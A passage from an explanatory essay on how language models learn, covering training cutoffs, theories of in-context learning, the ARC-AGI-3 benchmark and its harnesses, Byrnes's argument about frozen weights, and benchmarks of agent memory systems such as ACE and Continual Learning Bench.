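With a cutoff 6 months before release and a new version every 3 months, the average is 6 + 1.5 = 7.5 months. Anthropic did better than that in 2026. Someone who moved to each new Opus on the day it appeared, from 5 February to 22 September, was using a model whose data had ended about 4.4 months earlier on average. (This is the age of the newest material. Most of what a model learned from is much older.)

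An individual lesson can take longer to reach a released model. Suppose the supervisor at the bank had published her explanation about disputed payments on 1 February 2026, and Anthropic's crawler had collected it. It would have missed the January cutoff by a day, so Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 would all have come out without it. The first version in the table that could have contained it is Opus 5, nearly six months later, whereas the woman she explained it to could use it the same afternoon.

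The pipeline is slow to take in any one fact but enormously fast in total, because each round of training covers more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes. An agent can also look up recent facts with a search tool, without changing its weights. This works well enough for events in the news, but the judgement that the woman builds up over a month at the bank is much harder to look up.

### A new version and a model that has learned

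A developer can release a higher-numbered version of a model without adding new knowledge to it. The analyst firm SemiAnalysis claims in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months all the gains came from later stages of training. If so, those models got much better at reasoning without a new pretrained model. A developer can also pretrain a new model from random weights. Nothing then passes from the old weights to the new ones unless the developer arranges it, for instance by using the old model to write training data.

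Either way, the gains can be large. Mediasat reports that a team of about 1,000 Fable 5.2 agents rewrote the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, in a form that a computer can check step by step. An earlier research version of Claude had taken 11 days, nearly nine times as long. Some of the difference may come from the number of agents and the software that coordinated them, and Anthropic chose to publicise this example. But even if better weights account for all of the difference, it arose because Anthropic made a different model, not because the earlier one became faster through practice.

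For the bank, a new version is more like a better-educated replacement than an employee returning from a course. It may be better from the first day, but it has not dealt with any of the customers its predecessor served. It may also not work with the bank's existing software. Anthropic lists three changes in Fable 5.1 that can break software written for Fable 5. Some experience does carry over through the feedback and bug reports that Anthropic may train on, but Anthropic decides what to keep and when to use it.

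The old versions stay as they were. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 as all active, and the company will not retire Fable 5 before 9 June 2027. If the bank keeps its agent on Fable 5 until then, the agent's training data will be more than 16 months old, and a year of serving customers will not have changed its weights.

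## Learning within a task, with the weights fixed

The bank's agent applied the supervisor's correction at once because the correction was in its context. Its weights did not change, and researchers have proposed several explanations of how a model can learn this way.

### An invented rule

Suppose a user types "zem 4 =" and asks a language model for the next number. Zem is a made-up word, so the model can only guess, and it might give 12 a probability of 1%. Then she puts two lines in front, "zem 1 = 3" and "zem 2 = 6", and the probability of 12 rises to 90%. If she deletes the two lines, it drops back to 1%. (The percentages are invented.)

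A language model processes examples in its input with the same weights it uses for any other input, much as a calculator uses the same circuits for 2 + 2 and 3 + 3. Surprisingly, training produces weights that let the model work out a rule from the examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) drew wide attention to this ability. OpenAI's GPT-3, the model described in the paper, was trained only to predict text, but it did many tasks better when given a few worked examples, and larger models gained more from the examples than smaller ones.

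The likely reason is that ordinary text repeats itself. An article that introduces an unfamiliar name tends to use it again, and a list that starts in one format usually continues in it. A model that uses these patterns predicts the rest of the document better, so pretraining adjusts the weights to use them. Three early accounts of what the trained weights do have shaped most later research.

### Copying, descending and inferring

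Nearly all large language models are transformers, a network design in which components called attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, found heads that copy patterns. Such a head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the model more likely to write the token that followed it. If a text has mentioned "Mrs Okafor", the head helps the model write "Okafor" after the next "Mrs".

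"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured in-context learning by comparing how well a model predicted the 500th token of a text with how well it predicted the 50th. The model's advantage on the later token jumped early in training, in the same short period in which the copying heads formed. One-layer networks, which cannot normally form these heads because the operation takes two layers, showed no jump. Switching the heads off in small models removed much of the in-context learning. For large models, the evidence was mostly that the heads formed at the same time as in-context learning improved.

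Copying explains only part of the zem example. A second "zem 2 =" would bring back the 6, but there is no earlier "zem 4 =" to copy from. Olsson and colleagues suggest that these heads can also match things that are similar but not identical. Crosbie and Shutova (2024) found some support for this in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*. When they disabled the few per cent of heads that copied most strongly in two larger models, scores on abstract pattern tasks fell close to chance. But Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found that few-shot performance depends mainly on heads that pass on a compact code for the task itself, such as "give the opposite". This was clearest in the larger of the 12 models they tested. Many of these task-coding heads had begun as copying heads earlier in training.

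Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) proposed that the network runs a small training process of its own. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, they showed that attention layers can do the arithmetic of gradient descent on temporary numbers instead of on weights. Take a learner that assumes zem x = w × x, starts with w = 0, and tries to reduce half the squared error on the two examples. The gradient is the sum of x(wx − y) over the examples:

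1 × (0 − 3) + 2 × (0 − 6) = −15

With a step size of 0.1, w moves to 1.5, and the prediction for zem 4 is 6. A second step takes w to 2.25 and a third to 2.625. Each step halves the distance to the right value, 3.

The prediction after the first step can also be written without w:

0.1 × (3 × 1 × 4 + 6 × 2 × 4) = 6

After one step of gradient descent from zero weights, a linear model makes its prediction by multiplying each example's answer by its input and by the new input, then adding up the results. A simplified attention layer computes this kind of sum, so one layer can take one step of gradient descent and a stack of layers can take several. Von Oswald and colleagues trained small transformers on linear problems and found that the networks closely matched this construction. The linear model's weights exist only while the network processes the input.

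Those small transformers had simplified attention and were trained only on such problems. In *Do Pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) tested the idea on a real language model with 7 billion weights. They compared the model's behaviour when examples were in its context with its behaviour after gradient descent on the same examples. The two differed in several ways, including how much the order of the examples mattered. A transformer can therefore contain a learning procedure, but large language models probably don't rely on gradient descent to learn from examples in their context.

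The remaining account describes in-context learning as working out which familiar task is at hand. Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021) set it out in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. To predict a document well, a model has to infer what kind of document it is, and it can treat a row of examples in the same way:

p(answer | context) = sum over tasks of p(answer | task, context) × p(task | context)

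Suppose training has left the model with three candidates for zem: "add 2" at 50%, "triple" at 40%, and "square and add 2" at 10%. All three turn 1 into 3. The second example, 2 to 6, rules out "add 2". The other two keep their 4-to-1 ratio, so "triple" rises to 80% and "square and add 2" to 20%. For zem 4, the model therefore gives 12 a probability of 80% and 18 a probability of 20%. A third example, zem 3 = 9, would rule out "square and add 2" and leave only "triple".

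Xie and colleagues trained small models on artificial text from a mixture of hidden sources. The models learned in context, but they failed when the examples came from a kind of source missing from the training text. If large models have the same limit, in-context learning is closer to recognition than to learning. Consistent with this, *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) found that replacing the correct labels in the examples with random ones hardly lowered scores on classification tasks. But *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Wei, Wei and colleagues, 2023) reported that large models given swapped labels, with "negative" on every positive review, tended to follow the swap. Those models were learning more from the examples than which task to do.

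In *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on different numbers of regression problems. A transformer trained on only a few treated each new problem as if it had to be one of those. When the number of training problems passed a certain threshold, the transformer solved new ones almost as well as a good general method. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) found that the predictions of large language models broke a condition that any consistent Bayesian learner has to meet. The Bayesian account is therefore at best an approximation, and the regression result suggests that how far a frozen model can go beyond that account depends on the variety of its training.

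### A language from one book

Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web, so a model can hardly have learned it in pretraining. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) gave models a linguist's Kalamang grammar of several hundred pages, a word list and a small set of translated sentences, then asked for new translations. One person also learned from the same materials.

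They scored the translations with chrF, which measures how many short runs of letters a translation shares with a reference version, on a scale from 0 to 100. The best models scored 44.7 from Kalamang into English and 45.8 from English into Kalamang, while the person scored 51.6 and 57.0. In 2024 Google reported that its Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in far more text at once, translated into Kalamang about as well as the person.

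A model takes in such a book in minutes, but this is weaker support for premise 1 than it seems. The book contains both explanations of grammar and many Kalamang sentences with translations. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested the two separately in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* and found that almost all the improvement came from the translated sentences. They also trained the weights of a small translation model on such sentences, and it did about as well as the large model with the book in its context.

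The large model still learned to translate, but it learned very little by reading an explanation and applying it. The bank would hope the model could learn from its 700 policy documents in that way. The explanations helped more on tasks closer to grammar, such as labelling the parts of a word.

### Games without instructions

In the Kalamang test, people chose the material and gave it to the model. A new employee has to learn much of what she needs by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, built a benchmark of 135 small games to test that ability, which it presents in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

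Each game appears as a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and the option to click on a cell, and nothing moves until the player acts. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols such as keys or flowers. A model's prompt states that it is playing a game and should win, but not what counts as winning. The early levels are easy, and later ones combine what the player had to work out earlier.

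The foundation paid 458 members of the public to play in San Francisco and gave them one attempt at each game they saw. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* shows that at least two people beat each game, which is what the foundation means when it says, as it often does, that humans can solve 100% of them. On the 25 public games, players finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, while only two of the fourteen who tried another did.

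The score depends on how many moves a system makes. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the rule for each level:

level score = (human moves / AI moves)², up to a maximum of 1.15

The human figure is the median among the people who completed that level. A game's score is the average over its levels, with level 1 counting once, level 2 twice and so on. Suppose the human figure is 20 moves on each of five levels, and a model takes 20, 20, 40 and 40 moves on the first four and gets stuck on the fifth. Its level scores are 1, 1, 0.25, 0.25 and 0, so its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 0.75 + 1 + 0) / 15, or 32%. Thinking between moves doesn't lower the score, so ARC-AGI-3 tests sample efficiency, with moves as the examples.

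A system that scores 100% is therefore as efficient as the typical successful player, which is a higher standard than matching the typical player overall. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

### From 0.50% to 62.7%

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best result was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. (The Decoder, an AI news site, reported a best score of 0.37% at the time. ARC Prize later changed the human baseline from the second-best player to the median, which raised scores slightly.) ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* put the next Claude record at 1.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, and on 24 July Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

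All these figures come from the foundation's Standard harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes its moves back. It is deliberately plain and the same for every company's models. The figures are almost directly comparable, but around the time of the Opus 4.8 result the foundation reworded the prompt to invite models to carry notes from move to move.

Astra also scored 99.9%, on a different harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both results at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it answers:

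| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

With the Standard harness, Astra can remember only what it writes down in visible notes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. When the conversation gets too long, the adapter replaces older parts with a summary, a process OpenAI calls compaction. OpenAI had complained in July that without these features, GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again at every move. Turning them on raised that model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

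The 99.9% measures the model together with the memory management that its developer designed for it, and the 62.7% measures how well the model performs with a bare interface, so neither is the "true" score. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which mixes the two kinds of measurement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings that every customer can use and objects only to harnesses made for the benchmark.

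Evidence supports his objection. Researchers tailored a harness to a few of the public games, building into it what they, rather than the model, had learned. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% in one game, but in another the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

The table is also about as clean a demonstration of in-context learning as one could ask for. Both harnesses ran the same weights. At maximum effort, 36 points separate them, and the only thing that differs is what remains in the context from one move to the next. (The foundation runs each test once, which may be why Astra scored worse with low effort than with none.)

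### What Astra learned, and for how long

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a frontier model has learned how a game works, it generally needs about as many moves as people do. The foundation had expected people to keep using fewer moves even after AI systems could finish the games.

The networks that learned Go and Atari games did so by changing their weights, and they needed far more practice than people. Astra, by contrast, came to a game with a vast amount of training and then needed only a few moves in it. It also wrote itself notes in shorthand, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west".

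The result is weaker on cost. The $26,098 run covered 55 games, or about $475 each, while a human tester received about $13 per game attempted, plus a $5 bonus for each success.

It is also unclear how new the games were to Astra. The foundation believes that training on many similar puzzles inflated scores on the two earlier versions of its benchmark. As evidence, it cites a Gemini model that used the puzzles' own number code for colours, which was not in the prompt. The scored games in ARC-AGI-3 are secret and deliberately differ from the public ones, so memorising answers would not help, but practising on thousands of invented games in the same format might. The foundation tries to discount such preparation but cannot inspect a company's training data.

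Each game has fixed rules and a definite end, even if the games were entirely new. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and says the benchmark lacks the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. In real customer service, a customer disputing a payment may lie, change her mind, or complain three weeks later.

Scores rose during 2026 because developers trained new models that are better at learning in context. This somewhat supports the hope that varied practice teaches a model how to learn.

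The benchmark tests memory within a game, since a player who forgets what a key does will waste moves on later levels. It doesn't measure whether Astra would play the same game better the next day, or whether playing the other games would help it with the last one. Without stored notes, Astra would start afresh each time, whereas a person would remember the games and could explain them to someone else.

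### Byrnes on imitating a learner

Steven Byrnes, who researches AI safety and how the brain learns, thinks a model with fixed weights could not become an expert just by continuing to learn in one enormous context. He calls his point narrow and does not conclude that language models are stupid or can never lead to superintelligence.

He starts from systems that clearly learn over a long time, such as AlphaZero (a successor to AlphaGo Zero), a network learning an Atari game, or a human brain. Each has a rule for choosing the next action and another for permanently changing its own connections. Each can go from near incompetence to expertise by building on what it has already learned, and can discover things nobody showed it.

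Suppose we train a transformer to predict every move such a network makes over a million steps, as it goes from random play at the Atari game Breakout to mastery. We then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play by predicting the next move. To keep improving as the network would, it would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes using only temporary numbers. An ideal predictor with unlimited computing could search all possible programs and find the network's learning algorithm. Real training can only find the best transformer, and Byrnes sees no reason to expect a transformer with fixed weights to contain an entirely different learning system and run it for millions of steps. The practical way to find out what a long learning process produces is to run it, which changes the weights.

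He argues that a language model can imitate a person as they are today, or as they would be after a month of studying category theory, a branch of mathematics. But he thinks it can't imitate the month of study in a way that would carry over to years of work in a field missing from its training data.

Byrnes offers two thought experiments. In the first, someone writes a huge textbook on a new science, wildly unlike anything in the training data, and puts it into a model's context. Byrnes thinks the model could not understand, criticise and extend that science. The second borrows from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has described future AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". If a country of human geniuses were sealed in a datacenter with a virtual world to live in, they would have new sciences and new schools of philosophy after the equivalent of 100 years. Byrnes doubts that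 models with fixed weights would have anything comparable, though he allows that future ones might match what the people could do in a minute.

### Longer contexts, more thinking and distilled learning

Amodei has suggested that much longer contexts might do a good deal of what continual learning is meant to do. Current contexts are far too short to hold a career's worth of experience. Three hours of speech a day for 20 years comes to about 200 million words, more than 200 times what fits in a context of a million tokens. Compaction fits more in by dropping detail. Engineers may well keep extending contexts, but Byrnes's objection would apply even if length were unlimited, because he doubts how much a model with fixed weights can learn from the text in its context.

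Nobody has run the textbook experiment, and the closest evidence is mixed. Models learned little from the explanations in the Kalamang grammar, which fits Byrnes's prediction, though the models tested are now old. Astra worked out unfamiliar rules without a textbook, which fits it less well. But the games rely on ideas that a small child has, such as objects, symmetry and gravity, and a new science might require concepts that can't be built by combining familiar ones. Byrnes's claim about the textbook is best taken as a judgement that could turn out wrong.

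A model can also think in many steps by writing intermediate text and reading it back. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that, with enough such steps, a transformer can in principle carry out any computation that a conventional computer can finish in polynomial time (roughly, without the running time exploding as the problem grows). Training a neural network is one such computation. Byrnes's case therefore has to rest on how long imitation would take and on what training will actually find, not on imitation being impossible in principle. Imitation would take far too long. To copy a network with a million weights through a million updates, a model would have to write out a trillion numbers, which takes more than 300 years at 100 numbers a second.

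But a frozen model doesn't have to copy another learner's procedure to get equally good results. The Atari network that Byrnes uses as an example learns by enormous amounts of trial and error. Astra learned new games as efficiently as people do by forming a hypothesis, testing it and writing down what it found. This seems to me the weak point of the argument as applied to short tasks, since the argument rules out only one way of becoming competent. It is much less clear that hypotheses and notes can replace changes to the weights over 20 years or a century, and no experiment has run for anywhere near that long.

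In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested whether a transformer could learn to improve at tasks by imitating a learner. They recorded the full histories of RL agents going from novice to competent on many related tasks, and trained the transformer to predict each action from the history before it. With its weights frozen, the transformer then improved at new tasks from one attempt to the next, and it needed fewer attempts than the algorithm it had learned from.

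That result refutes the strongest reading of Byrnes, that a frozen imitator could never reproduce learning. He is hesitant to take it at face value, and the tasks were small. In one, the agent had to find an invisible goal in a dark room of 9 by 9 squares. A model that had picked up the habit "search until a square gives a reward, then go straight back to it" would improve in the same way. The new rooms differed from the old ones only in the goal's location, so the transformer could recognise the task and fill in that one missing fact, as the Bayesian account describes.

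Calling today's models imitators is also partly out of date. After pretraining, developers reward models for succeeding at tasks, so a model can learn ways of exploring that no text demonstrates. This weakens the premise that a model only copies what it has seen, but not the other half of the argument, because the weights of a model trained with rewards are still fixed after release.

The frozen models in the sealed datacenter fail because nobody may change their weights for a century. If they could write new training data and use it to train a successor, Byrnes would no longer count that as imitation, because the learning would come from the training code. His argument therefore limits what the bank's agent can become in a single long conversation, but it doesn't limit a developer who collects such conversations and trains on them.

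## Notes and memory carried between tasks

A bank can keep what its agent learned on Wednesday without retraining the model if software saves notes and adds them to the context of later conversations.

### From one conversation to the next

The memory system that Tablan and colleagues tested on simulated banking tasks works in four steps. First, the agent writes a note after the conversation has ended and it has been told whether it handled the case correctly. Waiting until then prevents it from storing a mistake it was confident about halfway through. The note contains one rule of the form "when this happens, do that" and a question that a later agent might ask, such as "Can a customer dispute a payment that is still pending?"

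Next, software filters the notes, and no person checks the result. It rejects malicious or worthless notes and merges duplicates into the older entries.

The third step comes when another customer writes in. A reminder attached to the customer's first message prompts the agent to search its memory. The agent types a query, and the software ranks the stored notes by how relevant they are and how useful agents found them before. The best matches enter the context as text, and the agent then uses them through ordinary in-context learning.

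Any of these steps can fail. The agent may write down the wrong lesson, never search its notes, or search them and miss the right lesson. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and its restricted twin, Mythos 5, lists a case in which Claude risked disrupting a meeting without checking its memory, which contained a solution.

### Four kinds of memory

| Memory | What it keeps | Who selects | What returns to the context |
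|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Every earlier message and result | Nobody | All of it |
| Notepad | Notes that the model revises as it works | The model | The whole notepad |
| Mem0 | Short memories extracted at each step | Software that runs automatically | The most relevant few, such as ten |
| ACE | A playbook of separate entries | A model in three roles | The playbook |

Keeping the full history in the model's context loses nothing, but the context eventually fills up. If each customer conversation takes 5,000 tokens, a million-token context is full after 200 customers, and the model has to process all the earlier conversations each time it serves the next one.

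Rewriting can keep a model's notes short, but it can also delete useful information. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that had 66.7% accuracy when its notes had grown to 18,282 tokens. At the next rewrite, the model cut the notes to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had scored with no notes.

They designed ACE to prevent this. A model in the role of Generator attempts a task and marks which playbook entries helped or misled it. As Reflector, it works out lessons from what went right and wrong, and as Curator it turns them into short new entries. Ordinary software then adds these to the playbook, so the model never rewrites all of it. The software also removes near-duplicates, and each entry carries counts of how often it helped and did harm. In their own tests, ACE beat strong rival methods by an average of 10.6%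 on agent tasks and 8.6% on financial ones.

### Continual Learning Bench

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) compared all four kinds of memory on six long tasks written for the study. Each task is a sequence of related problems with a hidden structure that an agent can find only by working through them. Two or three experts in the field reviewed each task.

| Domain | Sequence | Hidden structure | What changes on the way |
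|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 40 questions | What the obscure table and column names mean | A migration after question 20 renames tables and changes formats |
| Software repair | 19 bugs | Where the code and its tests are | A second project replaces the first after nine bugs |
| Radio monitoring | 90 scans | Which channels exist, including silent ones | Further channels start transmitting |
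| Disease forecasting | 20 sets of patient data | What determines survival in an invented disease | Each of five studies measures different things |
| Sales forecasting | 12 years | Growth and demand at three furniture stores | The agent sees a different store each year |
| Poker | 120 hands | The opponent's fixed habits | The opponent changes, and earlier ones return |

In the database task, the agent has to discover that prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for other products. It can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer scores the fraction of those 15 queries left unused, and a wrong answer scores zero. An agent that remembers the unit for electronics can answer later questions about them with fewer queries, while an agent with no record of earlier questions has to discover it again.

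A strong model could score well here without learning anything, so Asawa and colleagues ran every system both with its history and with a fresh start on each problem. They report the normalised gain:

normalised gain = (score with history − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 0.5513 on the database task with its history and 0.2050 without it. The maximum score is 1, so the gain is (0.5513 − 0.2050) / (1 − 0.2050) = 0.436, or 43.6% of the improvement that was still possible. A negative gain means the agent did worse with its history than without it.

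### A quarter of the possible gain

The best average over the six tasks was 25.4%, by Sonnet 4.6 with its plain history. Here are eight of the twelve systems:

| Memory | Model | Normalised gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.40 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $38.60 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.30 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.40 |
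| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.50 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.80 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.30 |
| Full history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% ± 3.8 | $15.20 |

(Claude Code keeps one continuing conversation and summarises it when it gets too long.)

The 95% intervals of the top four systems overlap, so their order could easily be due to chance. The true uncertainty is probably larger than these intervals show, because Asawa and colleagues ran each system five times with history but only once per task without it.

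They conclude that plain history beats systems built to manage memory. With GPT-5.4, this holds for ACE and the notepad, which gained less than half as much as plain history, but not for Mem0, which did just as well at the same cost. ACE was the most expensive system and learned almost nothing in radio monitoring, although it had the highest score in software repair.

The gains were also uneven across tasks. Applied to each task's published totals, the formula gives Sonnet 4.6 with plain history a gain of 71% in sales forecasting but only 7% in disease forecasting and 3% in poker. Sales forecasting accounts for nearly half of the 25.4% average. In that task, the company's data warehouse deletes each year's figures after the agent has seen them, so an agent with its history still has data that an agent without it has lost. Much of the best gain may therefore come from keeping records.

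With a notepad, the same model gained 75% in sales forecasting but lost 25% in poker. It won 115 big blinds (the standard unit of betting) over the 120 hands with the notepad, compared with 317 when it started each hand from scratch.

Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard gives slightly different figures, with plain history and Claude Code tied for the top gain at 24.1%. In late November 2026 it still listed the same twelve systems, and the newest models were Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, both released that spring. Snorkel AI was still preparing a human baseline for some of the tasks. Without it, the benchmark can't show whether people or AI systems learn faster.

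### Beliefs that change too much or too little

Some agents gave too much weight to the latest feedback. After scoring 0.945 in the sales task, one agent decided that it had overestimated demand for a king-size bed frame in New York and forecast flat sales of about 228 a year. After a nearly equal score of 0.936, it decided that it had underestimated demand and forecast growth of 16% a year, from 321 to 580 over five years. It ignored what it had seen of New York over the longer run.

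In the database task, Asawa and colleagues often saw agents form a wrong idea early and keep it after feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

An agent can also fail to use relevant information it has. In the fifteenth round of disease forecasting, the data lacked the variables that defined 28 of the 36 patient groups. The agent had seen those variables in earlier studies, and its notes covered them. But it decided that the groups belonged to some other study, gave all 28 the same survival figures, and scored close to zero.

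Asawa and colleagues split each gain in two to separate keeping old knowledge from picking up new knowledge. The first part is the gain on the first problem after a change, when the agent has only its earlier experience to go on, and the second is the gain on the problems that follow. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad carried over the most from before a change but adapted less well afterwards. ACE, and GPT-5.4 with its full history, carried over almost nothing, so nearly all their gain came from repeated practice under the same conditions.

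The sequences contain only 12 to 120 problems, which favours keeping the full history because most of it still fits in the context. A year's history at the bank would not fit, so the system would have to select what to include. Asawa and colleagues also did not test any system that updates its weights.

Memory systems look better in *SCLATE* (2026), which compared ten models over 346 rounds. Every kind of memory beat having none, for every model. But adding a separate memory system to the agent software's built-in notes lowered the score in 11 of 50 cases. Both benchmarks suggest that an agent should keep some memory between tasks, but that an elaborate memory is not reliably better than a simple one.

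Notes from one kind of work can make an agent worse at another. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) had agents repair code from several families of problems. An agent that used one memory for everything did slightly worse on average than an agent that never updated its memory. When the software checked each new instruction by running tests and retrieved it only for the family it came from, the agent did better than both.

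### A faster start on research problems

In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They gave five agents sequences of machine-learning problems, such as forecasting road traffic, usually with 30 minutes per problem. One copy of each agent kept its conversation and files from one problem to the next, and another started afresh each time.

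A quarter of the way through the time limit, copies of the agents that kept their history from earlier tasks led copies without it by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale. By the deadline, the average lead had shrunk to 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents still scored higher with their history. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly lower with it.

Experience built up to some extent. On artificial problems with a known shared structure, four of the five agents had a larger advantage on every later problem than on the first. Qin and colleagues also gave agents notes from related problems, shuffled notes, or no notes. The notes from related problems changed how the agents started and what they tried, but did not consistently improve the final result.

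This supports premise 1 in the sense of skill per hour. If the bank needs an answer in seven minutes, the agent that carries over experience from earlier tasks is much better, but if the bank can wait half an hour, there is hardly any difference. The figures for individual agents are unreliable, however, because three repeats with GPT-5.6 Sol gave speed gains that differed by up to 7 points, more than its average gain of 6.1.

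Qin and colleagues conclude that keeping experience and using it are separate abilities. They also describe AgentCL, a benchmark by Shu and others (2026) that arranges coding, research and reasoning tasks in controlled sequences. It tests an agent's memory and whether the agent can combine what it learned on different tasks. They cite Shu and others' warning that keeping experience doesn't always help.

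### Learning from a supervisor's correction

The banking study by Tablan and colleagues comes closest to having the supervisor explain the right rule. In one condition, the agent was told only whether it had handled each case correctly. In another, it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. The agent kept the notes through four rounds of the same tasks.

Mistral Large, which companies can run on their own computers, succeeded in 6.4% of attempts without notes. Its success rate rose to 10.3% when it learned from verdicts and to 17.0% when it also received corrections. With corrections, Claude Sonnet 5's rate rose from 24.8% to 39.7%. Sonnet solved 26 of the 97 tasks in the first round and 48 by the fourth.

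Learning from corrections led to more solved tasks than learning from verdicts, but the gains were less reliable. With corrections, Mistral Large solved 22 of the 84 tasks it had always failed without notes, compared with 5 when it learned only from verdicts. But after passing a task, it passed again in the next round only 65% of the time with corrections, compared with 88% with verdicts. The note was still stored after a failure, so saving a lesson did not guarantee that the agent would apply it.

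One objection is that the agent was copying, since it had received the correct actions for a task before meeting the same task again. Tablan and colleagues reply that another model played the customer, so no two conversations were identical and the agent had to recognise when a rule applied. They also gave Mistral Large and Sonnet 5 each other's notes, and both improved. Mistral Large reached 28.9% with Sonnet 5's notes, much better than with its own.

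The second reply is weak because both models faced the same 97 tasks, so stored answers would help either one. The first-round results also count against it. By the last tasks of that round, the agent's store already held lessons from most of the others, yet Mistral Large solved 9 tasks with corrections and 6 with no memory at all, a difference that could be chance. Lessons from one task did little for the next. Tablan and colleagues think this is because each task depends on its own rule, which is plausible. The study therefore shows agents remembering how to handle a recurring case, but leaves open whether they got better at customer service.

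The feedback was also always correct and arrived at once, which a real bank can't count on.

### Anthropic's claim for Fable 5

Newer models may be better at using notes. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported a test with Slay the Spire, a card game in which the player builds up a deck. Keeping files between games improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's, and Fable 5 reached the final act three times as often.

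The announcement does not give the scores, and the system card has no section on the game. A threefold larger gain could mean that notes raised Fable 5 by 6 points and Opus 4.8 by 2, or Fable 5 by 30 and Opus 4.8 by 10. Readers cannot calculate a normalised gain without the scores and the maximum possible score. The result also comes from only one game, chosen by the company that sells the model. However, the claim does compare how much each model benefited from memory, which is the right thing to measure, and not just their final scores.

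### Can a database hold a skill?

If learning means changing the weights, none of these agents learned anything. The case for counting notes as learning is partly practical. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) points out that people can read the notes, developers can use them immediately without retraining, and other models can use them too. It adds that notes are immune to catastrophic forgetting because writing them doesn't change the weights. The weights are indeed unaffected, but notes can lose their lessons just as thoroughly, as the playbook did when it shrank from 18,282 tokens to 122.

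A folder can hold programs as well as facts. In the sales task, agents could save their programs and the small forecasting models they had trained, then run them again the following year. A saved program can fit a growth curve for the agent, which only has to know when to run it. Much office work could probably be stored this way.

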